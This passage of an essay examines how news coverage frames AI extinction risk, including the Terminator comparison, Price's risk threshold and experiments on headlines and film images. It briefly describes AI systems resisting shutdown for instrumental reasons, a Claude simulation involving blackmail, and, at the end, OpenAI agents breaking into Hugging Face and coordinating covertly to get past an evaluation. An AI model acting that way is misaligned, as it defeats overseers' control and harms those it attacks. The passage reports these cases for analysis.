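These figures don't refute Javorsky's complaint about Terminator pictures. The study covered all articles about AI, while she was talking about articles on AI risk, where robots may well be more common. Her complaint also goes back to the institute's early years, before the German sample begins, and the sample has no tabloids. An automated study that Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues cite found that robots were the most common type of image in AI news from 2015 to 2019, and were becoming more common. Editors still use them. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing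 us all* (Franzen, 2026), an article on the technology site VentureBeat, has an AI-generated picture of a robot staring at knives above the text, though it tells readers to worry more about people who use AI to oppress and kill other people.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often the disclaimer appears. The belief that it is a stock remark rests on examples like these and on the irritation of people who keep getting the question. Searching for the word "Terminator" would not be enough to count it, because the search would find Rogoyski's serious warning and miss Ahuja's reassurance. Researchers would have to record which part of the film each speaker rejected, and whether the article then described loss of control in some other way.

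Academics were tired of *The Terminator* well before the extinction statement. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) draws on interviews in the summer of 2020 with 25 scholars from fields including computing, literature, education and AI ethics. When asked which stories about AI dominate public discussion, the scholars mentioned *The Terminator* more than any other fiction, followed by HAL. One called the idea of machines replacing humans "absolute nonsense" because AI systems were inflexible and could do only narrow tasks. Another expected the future to be "more like Google than like The Terminator".

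The scholars disagreed about how likely superintelligence was, but agreed that talk of it drew attention away from what AI could do now and from people whose views nobody was asking for. They wanted stories about everyday life, such as AI that helps with housework, care for the elderly or conservation. Newsrooms that followed this advice would print less about loss of control, but because such stories are mostly about benefits, they might not print more about bias or surveillance.

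Chubb and colleagues point out that they studied what experts believe about AI stories, not the stories themselves. The interviews also predate ChatGPT, but they show that many academics wanted to hear less about superintelligence when the companies had far less to gain from it. The same academics blamed the companies for much of the hype, and several wanted the companies to have less say over which stories people hear.

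One interviewee interpreted *2001* much as people worried about AI might. In this reading, HAL kills the crew because the system ranked the mission above their lives, which is "an error of specification from a software standpoint". Yudkowsky calls this the alignment problem.

### The argument that Skynet is a good comparison

Skluug claimed no expertise but argued that the advocates had misread the film. Both the fiction and the real concern assume that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. If that is the worry, the honest answer to Yglesias's question would have been yes. In Skluug's view, telling people that the danger is nothing like the one story they know makes them feel stupid, and the advocate then has to explain the risk from scratch.

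Advocates usually object that the film's machines hate people, whereas a real AI would harm people only because they were in its way. They call the underlying idea instrumental convergence, meaning that systems with very different goals share intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. An AI built to run a power grid can't run it if an engineer shuts it down, so it has a reason to stop the engineer whether or not it hates him.

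But Skynet attacks people to preserve itself, not out of hatred. In the first film, a soldier from the future explains that it came to see all people as a threat, including those on its own side. In the second, its operators panic when it becomes self-aware and "try to pull the plug", and it fights back by launching missiles at Russia so that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home. Skluug is right about Skynet's motive, and Kelsey Piper's summary of the plot was wrong. Skluug suspects that critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a program compares humanity to a plague.

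Skluug also took up four better objections.

People who ask whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* are asking whether machines could exterminate humanity. Pointing out that time travel is absurd doesn't answer their question.

*The film makes the fight too even.* Humans hold out against Skynet for years, and Skynet never does anything especially clever, whereas a superintelligent AI might win at once. Skluug agrees, and concludes that advocates should say the real danger is worse than *The Terminator*.

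The most serious objection is that AI could go wrong in other ways. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described two kinds of failure. In one, people gradually hand over control to systems that pursue the wrong measures of success. In the other, systems that seek influence suddenly turn on people when something breaks. The news site Vox covered both under a headline saying that an AI disaster would be creepier than *The Terminator*. Christiano replied that Vox had misunderstood the sudden version. By "influence" he had meant control of resources, including armies, so that version "really is more like Terminator". He suspected that the article's theme might have shaped its account of his work. If so, the disclaimer distorted the reporting even in an article that took the risk seriously.

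Skluug thinks most people who make the disclaimer really do so to avoid sounding crazy, and calls this dishonest as well as short-sighted. Audiences find the plot of *The Terminator* silly largely because it has an AI wiping out humanity. An advocate who denies the resemblance and then describes an AI that wipes out humanity will confuse them or make them suspect that she is hiding something.

These replies don't refute Christiano's gradual failure, which has no moment when the machine fights back. Someone expecting Skynet could live through it without noticing. The films also tie the danger to the machine becoming self-aware, but the argument about goals doesn't depend on self-awareness. Thomas seems to make the same link in his comments for the Science Media Centre. He wrote that nobody could tell when a critical point had passed, because there is no definite way to detect whether an AI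 is conscious. But a system can resist shutdown without being conscious, and people can test whether it does.

Yglesias came to agree with skluug in his newsletter. He distinguished the android in the leather jacket, which is most of what people remember, from the nuclear war that Skynet starts offscreen. He recommended answering "Basically!" when someone asks whether AI safety is about the Terminator, and then explaining the difference. He also argued that because researchers like Grefenstette find the films so annoying, researchers who worry about AI should embrace them. That annoyance shows at most that the films frighten people, which is a reason to use them only if the comparison is accurate. Yglesias wasn't sure that broad public awareness mattered much.

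### The *Nature* editorial and the low bar

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It was one of the sources Swoboda and colleagues used to reconstruct the Distraction Argument. The editors called talk of existential risk "fearmongering" and contrasted it with serious discussion of "actual risks". They compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand that helps technology firms attract investment and avoid regulation. Like the comments the Science Media Centre collected, this dismissal came from the scientific world.

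The philosopher Huw Price, who helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answered within weeks in a draft, *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023). The fuller version is *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). Its title is his proposed slogan for the risk-management rule that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Who has to prove what depends on which mistake would be worse. An emergency room tests many patients who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a wasted test. Criminal courts lean the other way, because convicting an innocent person is the error they most want to avoid.

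Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after cold weather damaged seals in its booster rockets. Engineers had argued for hours against the launch, but managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the chance at about one in 100. For a risk to eight billion people rather than a crew of seven, Price suggests a stricter standard, roughly that of commercial aviation, which has about three serious accidents a year with 100,000 flights a day, or around one in 10 million flights.

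An obvious worry about this rule is that it could make us act on any threat, however unlikely, if the stakes are high enough. Suppose a stranger says he will kill all eight billion people by magic unless you give him ten dollars. If you allow one chance in a billion that he can, the expected loss is eight lives, and paying seems worth it. If you refuse, he can threaten a trillion people. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and a rule that made you pay every such stranger would be useless.

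Price accepts the point but thinks it doesn't apply, because the probabilities that AI researchers give are "very far from tiny". The arithmetic supports him. Suppose an editor is 99 percent sure that the researchers are wrong and the true risk is zero, but allows a 1 percent chance that those who put extinction at 10 percent are right. Her own estimate is then 0.01 × 0.10, or one in a thousand, which is 10,000 times Price's bar. To get below the bar, she would have to think there was less than a one-in-a-million chance that the researchers are right. That much confidence about a new technology is almost never justified, especially when experts disagree.

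His argument therefore doesn't need tiny probabilities, but it depends heavily on the researchers' numbers. Price replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either. But those engineers could examine and test the seals, while AI researchers have no earlier extinctions to study. Still, the editor's calculation shows how far someone could discount the numbers before they stopped mattering.

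The rule is less useful for deciding what to do. An emergency room can set a low bar for giving a heart test because the test is cheap. AI safety research and outside testing of models are also cheap compared with what companies spend on AI, so the rule easily supports both. A halt to AI development would be expensive and might delay medicines that would save lives, so a supporter would have to show that the risk was high enough to justify the expense and the possible delay.

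Another reply is that importance isn't enough. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which appeared the day after the extinction statement, argues that a global priority should also be urgent, as the pandemic and the war in Ukraine were. It adds that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should have shut down their data centres at once. Price concedes that nobody is about to launch an AI as capable as humans "tomorrow", but notes that decisions made now may limit later ones. Cohn had observed that international rules for disease and nuclear weapons took years to negotiate. The objection was stronger in 2023 than in 2026, when Dario Amodei wrote of 6 to 12 months.

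Price, like Brauner and Chan (2023) in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, wants people to care about both kinds of risk. His rule applies only to people who want to set the extreme risks aside, so it doesn't make bias or fraud less important. Most of the dismissals on the Science Media Centre's page don't meet it. Sharkey wrote that there was no evidence of an existential threat, which doesn't show that the chance is below one in 10 million. Mendez Maldonado called a takeover unlikely "with current technology", which leaves out the technology people were warning about. Veliz thought serious harm to people and democracy was much more likely than extinction. She would be right if the chances were 60 percent and 5 percent, but 5 percent is half a million times Price's threshold.

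## What risk headlines and film images do to readers

The hypothesis about newsroom habits is right only if stories about near-term harms and the stock "not the Terminator" disclaimer make readers less worried about loss of control. The largest experiments on AI headlines tested the distraction hypothesis, which is nearly the reverse claim that stories about extinction make readers less worried about near-term harms.

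### Three experiments on distraction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. The experiments included 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The samples were balanced by gender and ideology, and nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, filing their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they couldn't pick convenient ones afterwards.

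Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risk, another read five about near-term harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the style the same across groups. As a result, no participant saw a headline as the *Daily Star* would have printed it, next to a picture of a robot with red eyes.

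Participants then rated existential risks, near-term harms and benefits. In February they rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each one. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this "capability" question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions.

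The table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance even if no effects were real. The adjusted p-values correct for this.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | p | Adjusted p |
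|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, capability | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Existential risk, capability | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Existential risk, capability | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Near-term harm, capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Near-term harm, capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Near-term harm, capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
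| Near-term harm, impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Near-term harm, impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Near-term harm, likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Near-term harm, likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause it by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to one reader in four moving up a single step. The published p-values imply a standard deviation of roughly 1.25 points, so Cohen's d is about 0.2, a small effect. The effect looks smaller still on the ten-point scale, where it no longer meets the adjusted significance threshold.

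Only one of the seven near-term results suggests distraction. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of near-term harms 0.42 lower on the ten-point scale (adjusted p = 0.051). This narrowly misses the conventional cutoff but is still some evidence. However, in the larger June experiment, the change was +0.11, and its p-value implies a plausible range of about −0.18 to +0.40, which excludes a fall as large as the one in May.

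The two experiments differed in ways that might explain the gap. Half of the May participants were British, and each person in May rated one randomly chosen statement about near-term harms, while people in June rated all of them. The gap could also be due to chance. The May participants rated near-term harms as more likely after reading about extinction, which is odd if reading about extinction distracts people from those harms. If a reader initially rated both the likelihood and impact of near-term harms at 7 out of 10 and then shifted by the May amounts, the product of the two ratings would fall from 49 to about 48.

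The June results are the best evidence that risk headlines don't distract individual readers from near-term harms. Calculations from the p-values suggest that the data are consistent with falls in near-term ratings of at most about a tenth of a point for capability and a fifth of a point for likelihood and impact, all on ten-point scales. Hoes and Gilardi call the evidence on near-term harms mixed and say they found no consistent sign of distraction, but the June sample supports a stronger statement against it.

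People also rated AI as less capable of causing existential harm than near-term harm, and thought existential harm less likely, even after reading five headlines about extinction. They rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, which is strange if taken literally, because it equates human extinction with biased software. Perhaps participants gave existential harm a lower impact rating because they didn't believe it would happen. Either way, these ratings probably reflect a general attitude more than a considered estimate of harm.

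### Turning the result around

The hypothesis about company sources depends on the reverse effect, in which near-term stories lower concern about loss of control. Hoes and Gilardi had a group that read only about near-term harms, so their data could test this, at least for existential risk. Their article reports coefficients only for the existential headlines, but the data are in a public archive, and somebody could run the comparison in an afternoon.

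If near-term headlines turned out to leave worry about extinction unchanged, a weaker form of the hypothesis would still hold, because existential headlines do raise belief in existential risk. An editor who never runs existential headlines wouldn't reduce anyone's concern, but her readers would miss the quarter-point rise that other readers get. How much this matters depends on whether that rise fades within days or grows with each story, and the experiments measured readers in only one sitting.

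Repeated alarming headlines about AI might slowly persuade people, or bore them. Agenda-setting research follows issues over weeks and months because a single story rarely changes what people think the government should do, and the same is probably true of stories about AI.

The experiments also can't refute Andrew Ng's argument about regulators' limited time, because a participant can rate both extinction and job loss nine out of ten, whereas an editor has limited space on the front page. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants to rank the risks and to consider a petition for responsible AI, which are both closer to a trade-off, but their article concentrates on the ratings. Support for a petition is also different from worry. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a message test in which existential risk was the theme that mobilised people least.

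### Skynet, Ultron and a sentence of text

An earlier experiment used the film itself. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults, supplied by the research organisation NORC, in March 2020. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI, followed by one of two further sentences, both or neither. The "social progress" sentence said that AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. The "Pandora's box" sentence said that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity".

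Bingaman and colleagues combined each of these four versions with one of four picture conditions. Participants saw no picture, an Amazon smart speaker and the Siri logo, two friendly household robots, or a set of film villains (the Skynet logo, a Terminator, and Ultron, the murderous AI in an *Avengers* film). They then said whether they supported developing AI, funding AI research and banning AI. The researchers combined the answers into one score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support for AI).

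The pictures of film villains made no significant difference to support for AI when averaged over the different texts (p = 0.25). The text had a small effect. Support averaged 2.59 among people who read the progress sentence and 2.41 among those who read the Pandora's box sentence (d = 0.17). Neither group differed significantly from people who read no extra sentence, who averaged 2.50.

Pictures did seem to matter when combined with text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw Skynet and Ultron beside the Pandora's box sentence, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the smart speaker beside the progress sentence. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people who knew little about AI needed the text to understand what a picture was supposed to mean.

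Chance accounts for part of the gap between 2.22 and 2.70, which looks like the biggest effect in the study. The sixteen combinations split the sample into groups of about 120. With a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, the highest and lowest group averages would typically differ by about 0.3 even if no sentence or picture had any effect. The statistical test for the combination allows for this and was still significant (p = 0.01), though the effect it measured was small.

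For newsrooms, the findings probably matter most when the headline and picture agree. An editor who puts a Terminator above a story on extinction may push readers further than the words alone would. The same picture above a story about mortgage software would probably do little, if Bingaman and colleagues are right that a picture needs the text to explain it. But their scores measure support for AI, not fear of losing control of it. A reader could see the Pandora's box sentence, worry much more about runaway machines and still want public money for AI research, perhaps to make it safer.

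Photographs of film robots may also have less effect than people think, because few readers have the films in mind. The same survey asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) report in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* that 11 percent mentioned science fiction, and only 35 of 1,936 people named the Terminator or Skynet. Far more gave answers such as "robots" or "computers". Those who mentioned science fiction were no more hostile to AI than anyone else, but people who described AI as a danger, for example by saying that it would take over, were noticeably more hostile.

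Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,205 of the same people again six months later. Watching a lot of science fiction did not, by itself, predict a change in support for AI. It was associated with falling support among people who also talked about technology often, and with rising support among people who followed technology news, which was mostly positive that year. The study was not an experiment, since participants chose what to watch, but the results fit the idea that people interpret a film through what else they hear.

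### Killer robots

Political scientists have studied whether the same films influence opinion on a proposed treaty against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each one. Campaigners for the treaty call these weapons "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse them of scaremongering with film plots. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested the assumptions behind both the label and the accusation in an experiment on 1,000 Americans, which they published in *International Studies Quarterly* and describe on the political science site Good Authority.

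In one survey experiment, researchers varied whether the questions used the term "autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". They also asked participants which science fiction films and series on a list they had seen, asking this before the weapons questions for half of them and after for the other half. Neither change had a significant overall effect. People who had seen many of the films were more opposed to the weapons, especially when the film questions came first.

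The experiment is fairly good evidence that merely mentioning *The Terminator* doesn't frighten most people, since asking someone whether she has seen it is about as direct a reminder as a reporter's remark that AI is not like the film. As evidence about the disclaimer, it has two weaknesses. With 500 people in each half, it would probably have missed any effect smaller than about d = 0.18. It also concerned weapons that a general buys and switches on, which are very different from a system that nobody can switch off. People can oppose such weapons for reasons unrelated to films, and Carpenter and Young found that they mostly do.

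The finding about fans is harder to interpret. Carpenter and Young could randomise the order of the questions but not how many films people had watched, and people who watch films about killer robots may differ from everyone else in other ways. Still, film references mean the most to fans, so a disclaimer might affect only them, and a national average would hide that effect.

*From Skynet to Siri* (Obozintsev, 2018), a master's thesis at the University of Delaware, had already reported little effect in a small experiment. In it, 176 students read one of four versions of a newspaper article on gadgets that detect emotions, with added benefits, dangers, both or neither. Students who read both felt more positive emotion, and nothing else changed. That is not surprising, because an experiment with about 44 students per group can reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.6 or more, which is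 larger than almost any effect in this field.

Obozintsev also counted fictional AIs in 64 American news stories, the nearest thing to a count of film references in AI coverage. Nine stories mentioned one, and four mentioned *The Terminator*. Those four were typically about autonomous weapons, as in the phrase "Terminator conundrum" for the question of how much freedom to give such weapons. In this tiny sample, reporters used the film more to raise alarm than to reassure readers.

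### Longer reading and a public talk

Five headlines or a single sentence is a weak treatment. Several pages on the dangers of AI might change readers' views much more, and two studies from 2026 give some idea of how much.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI as if it were a person, for instance by saying that a model "thinks", affects readers' views. They gave Americans seven or eight pages of explanatory articles, either with or without such language. The wording made little or no difference on almost every question, including whether people risk losing control of AI. The result is also relevant to "not the Terminator" disclaimers, since a passing phrase about a film is also a matter of wording.

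To check whether reading could change anyone's mind at all, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people a packet of alarming material. It contained extracts from the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article on Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Participants answered questions before and after reading, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed a test on the contents.

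Hou and colleagues found that people came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. They measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 to one for opinion of AI's effect on society and 37 to one for confidence in testing. The result on loss of control was inconclusive.

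Surprisingly, reading eight pages on catastrophe, including a chatbot that resorts to blackmail, did not clearly raise belief that people could lose control of AI, perhaps because of the study's design. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues used different statements about loss of control before and after the reading. If the later statements were harder to agree with, a real rise in worry would have been hidden. The questions on testing also changed, so the drop in confidence may partly reflect the different questions. Hou and colleagues asked the same question about society both times, so a change in wording can't explain that shift. However, they did not compare these readers with a group that answered the questions twice without reading the alarming packet in between.

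The largest shifts come from the least controlled setting. Kestin and Soares (2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) polled the audience at a talk Nate Soares gave at Harvard in March. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then took questions from the audience and from Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded.

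Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, though most people (61 percent) did not change their answer. Those who had heard only a little about the subject before changed most, with nine of the 15 raising their estimate and none lowering it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

This audience doesn't represent newspaper readers, because its members already put the chance of catastrophe at about even and had chosen to attend a talk based on a book with that title. The study had no control group, and the speaker co-wrote the paper measuring how persuasive his talk was. Some people may have raised their answers because they had just listened to him for an hour. The pattern among newcomers still deserves attention, since most newspaper readers are closer to them than to the experts. It also fits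 McCombs's finding that media influence is strongest on people who care about a topic but feel unsure about it.

Together, the experiments suggest that readers respond to what a text tells them about danger, and that film images and phrases such as "killer robots" add little unless the text or the reader's own interests already point the same way. The more people read or hear about catastrophe, the more they believe in it, though they don't always become more convinced that it will come from losing control of AI. On this evidence, a newspaper that drops stories about loss of control affects its readers more than one that runs them with a silly remark about *The Terminator*.

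### An experiment on the disclaimer itself

No published experiment appears to have tested the "not the Terminator" disclaimer. Bingaman and colleagues showed people the Terminator, and Carpenter and Young reminded people of films, but neither study told them that real AI was different. So nobody knows whether the disclaimer reassures readers, frightens them or goes unnoticed.

A "not the Terminator" disclaimer may affect readers in one of three ways. They may hear it as a dismissal and worry less. They may stop picturing the ridiculous film scenario and take the real danger more seriously, as Kelsey Piper hoped. Or they may forget the denial and remember only the film, in which case the disclaimer should have the same effect as a Terminator picture.

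There is already some evidence against Kelsey Piper's version. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with the extinction statement, and why. Its report, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, found that 36 percent of those who disagreed thought other problems were more important, 23 percent did not believe AI would cause extinction and 22 percent thought it was not a threat yet. Only 2.9 percent, about ten people, dismissed the fear as science fiction. Another 5 percent believed AI was not intelligent or sentient enough to do harm, and some of them reasoned that a machine without emotions would have no motive to take over. A good disclaimer could correct that mistake by explaining that the danger doesn't depend on hatred. Even if it persuaded everyone in both groups, it would win over only about one American in forty. The true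 share of people put off by films could be higher, because some may not know or admit that a film influenced them.

A proper test would give everyone the same news story about loss of control and change only the film reference. The Hugging Face break-in would make a good subject because it really happened. The story should be about 400 words long and end with a quotation from the same named scientist in every version, since readers may react to who gives a warning as well as to its content.

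| Group | Picture | Scientist's closing remark |
|---|---|---|
| Plain story | Rows of servers | "We need to understand how these agents got out." |
| Film picture | A Terminator | "We need to understand how these agents got out." |
| Disclaimer | Rows of servers | "This is not the Terminator. We need to understand how these agents got out." |

The plain story also needs a picture, or a difference between the first two groups might come from having a picture at all. After reading, participants would say how much they agreed that people may one day be unable to turn advanced AI systems off, which is close to a statement that Hou and colleagues used. They would also rate near-term harms and say what they thought the government should deal with first. Last, researchers should ask what the story was about and whether it mentioned a film. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value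 Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar check, in which people who had read positive or negative news articles about factory robots rated the articles very differently. Such a check shows that readers noticed the slant, which is necessary for an effect but does not prove one.

The number of participants a study needs depends on the smallest effect the researchers want to detect. To detect an effect of size d with two equal groups, the usual formula is n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d², or about 15.7/d² people in each group. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real effect of that size at 80 percent.

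| Effect size (d) | People per group | Total for three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 | 1,179 |
| 0.17 | 543 | 1,629 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 4,710 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 18,840 |

Bingaman and colleagues found an effect of 0.17 when they compared two opposite sentences about the whole future of AI. One remark at the end of a news story will almost certainly have a smaller effect, so 1,570 people per group is the more sensible target. The total of 4,710 is slightly smaller than Hoes and Gilardi's June sample. NORC paid participants three dollars each in 2020, and at that rate the payments would come to about $14,000, before the survey firm's fees.

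A study of that size would be useful even if it found no difference between the groups, because it would rule out any effect larger than about 0.07 in either direction and could settle the argument about the remark. With 543 people per group, the margin would be about 0.12, too wide to rule out an effect that might matter across millions of readers. Researchers can also reduce the sample they need by asking the loss-of-control question a week before the story as well as after it. If the two answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first cuts the number of people needed by about half.

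It would be worth the money to add a fourth group that reads a dismissive version: "This is not the Terminator. That is just not going to happen." As JD Vance and Kelsey Piper showed, the meaning of "not the Terminator" depends on what comes next. If only the dismissive version lowered worry, the dismissal would be the cause, and reporters could keep the film reference as long as they also reported what the scientist feared. The fourth group would bring the total to 6,280 people. The researchers should also recontact everyone a week later, because none of the experiments on headlines, pictures or killer robots tested whether the effect outlasted the survey, and a remark that people soon forget can hardly change what they ask of a government.

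## Whether it matters to readers who gives the warning

A reporter's choice of source can affect both what an article covers and how much of it readers believe. Company chiefs and professors signed the same sentence about extinction in 2023, so an experimenter could easily print one warning under different names and compare readers' reactions. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on loss of control. The existing evidence covers other subjects or measures trust instead of persuasion.

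### The same text from a scientist and a news outlet

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied both the message and its source. They recruited Americans through Prolific, kept the 2,142 who had paid attention, and compared five randomly assigned groups. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, two read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland, and the fifth read nothing. The two texts for each message were nearly identical, except that one cited a scientist or a scientific study and the other cited a news article.

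Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to +100 (positive). The group that read nothing averaged 8.5, and the table shows how far each text moved ratings from that average.

| Message | Citing a scientist | Citing a news article |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI uses a lot of energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Changing the message moved the average by about 50 points, and changing the speaker moved it by at most two. The speaker significantly affected only one outcome, the wish for an AI-enabled fridge, which rose more when the good news came from a scientist (p = 0.036). The survey had about 14 outcomes, so chance alone could explain one such result.

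This is fair evidence that readers treat a scientist and a news outlet alike when both are passing on research. It doesn't show how readers treat company speakers, because neither source sells AI. The two sources were also nearly the same, since the news article reported scientists' findings. And the texts gave figures that readers could look up, such as 29.2 terawatt-hours a year. A forecast that people will lose control of AI contains little they can check, so they have to rely more on their opinion of whoever is making it.

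### Whom people trust on AI

The public trusts even scientists somewhat less when their subject is AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* describes surveys in which a nationally representative panel of Americans rated scientists on credibility, prudence, bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society. People rated AI scientists below climate scientists and scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. The ratings did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025, although far more people were using AI.

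It is unclear how this affects readers' response to a professor's warning. Respondents may have pictured company laboratories when they read "AI scientists". And someone who thinks AI research has unintended consequences already believes much of what the professor is warning about.

Company leaders seem to be trusted less than independent scientists. In May 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult asked 1,501 American adults whom they trusted to make decisions about AI. According to the Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 54 percent trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some". Only 13 percent trusted the chief executives of AI companies "a lot", and 34 percent trusted them "not at all". The gap is uncertain because these figures use different cut-offs, and the share who trusted executives at least "some" could be anywhere from 13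 to 66 percent. Sponsors of the Network's gala include Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Other polls have had similar results. Sanchis, whose count of commentators put chief executives first, also surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries and found that academics were the most trusted voices on AI and chief executives among the least. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults published by the Future of Life Institute, university researchers were the most trusted guides on AI safety. One in five respondents trusted nobody, as did 30 percent of those who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects. People can evidently worry about AI without trusting any source on it.

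Two groups think better of AI executives than the general public does. In Morning Consult's poll, Americans preferred their member of Congress's judgment on AI regulation to an AI company chief's by 34 to 26 percent, but people who used AI several times a day preferred the chief's by 44 to 34 percent. Bryson Gillette also tested people's knowledge of current AI, and the lowest-scoring 15 percent trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted researchers at universities and non-profits.

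Warning about AI's dangers doesn't seem to have made Dario Amodei of Anthropic more trusted than his rivals. TechSpot reported a CNBC poll, published in August 2026, that asked Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft came first with 35 percent, followed by Sam Altman with 31 and Elon Musk with 30, while Amodei got 24. But he is less famous than the others, and many people will say they don't trust a name they don't know.

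Most of these polls covered only Americans. According to Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), Americans are growing more negative about AI even as they find more reasons to use it, and the industry is now among the least trusted that the firm tracks. But almost all of the distrust is in the English-speaking developed world, so a company chief's warning might be taken more seriously in Brazil than in the United States.

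### Why a distrusted speaker can still persuade

These polls asked who acts responsibly or who should make decisions. Someone may believe Altman's warnings that his products are dangerous precisely because they think he is reckless. A careful reader should consider how much more likely the speaker is to give the warning if the danger is real than if it isn't.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that loss of control is a serious danger, or odds of 1 to 4. She expects a professor to warn about it 80 percent of the time if it is serious and 40 percent of the time if it isn't, so his warning doubles her odds and raises her estimate to 33 percent. She expects company chiefs to be reassuring, and thinks one would warn about it 40 percent of the time if it is serious and only 5 percent of the time if it isn't. If she heard the warning from a chief instead, it would multiply her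 original odds by eight and raise her estimate to 67 percent.

But if she agrees with the critics who think warnings of danger help sales, she will expect the chief to give the warning whether or not it is true. The warning then gives her no new information, and she stays at 20 percent. The same executive could be the most persuasive speaker or the least, depending on what the reader believes about the industry's motives. Few readers do this arithmetic, but many probably reason roughly this way, and a poll about trust can't show which conclusion they reach.

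### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-known recent test of these ideas used a real event rather than a forecast. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what the agents did between 7 and 13 July.

METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, where earlier accounts had mentioned one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board while trying to work out how to get past a common hacking evaluation. OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

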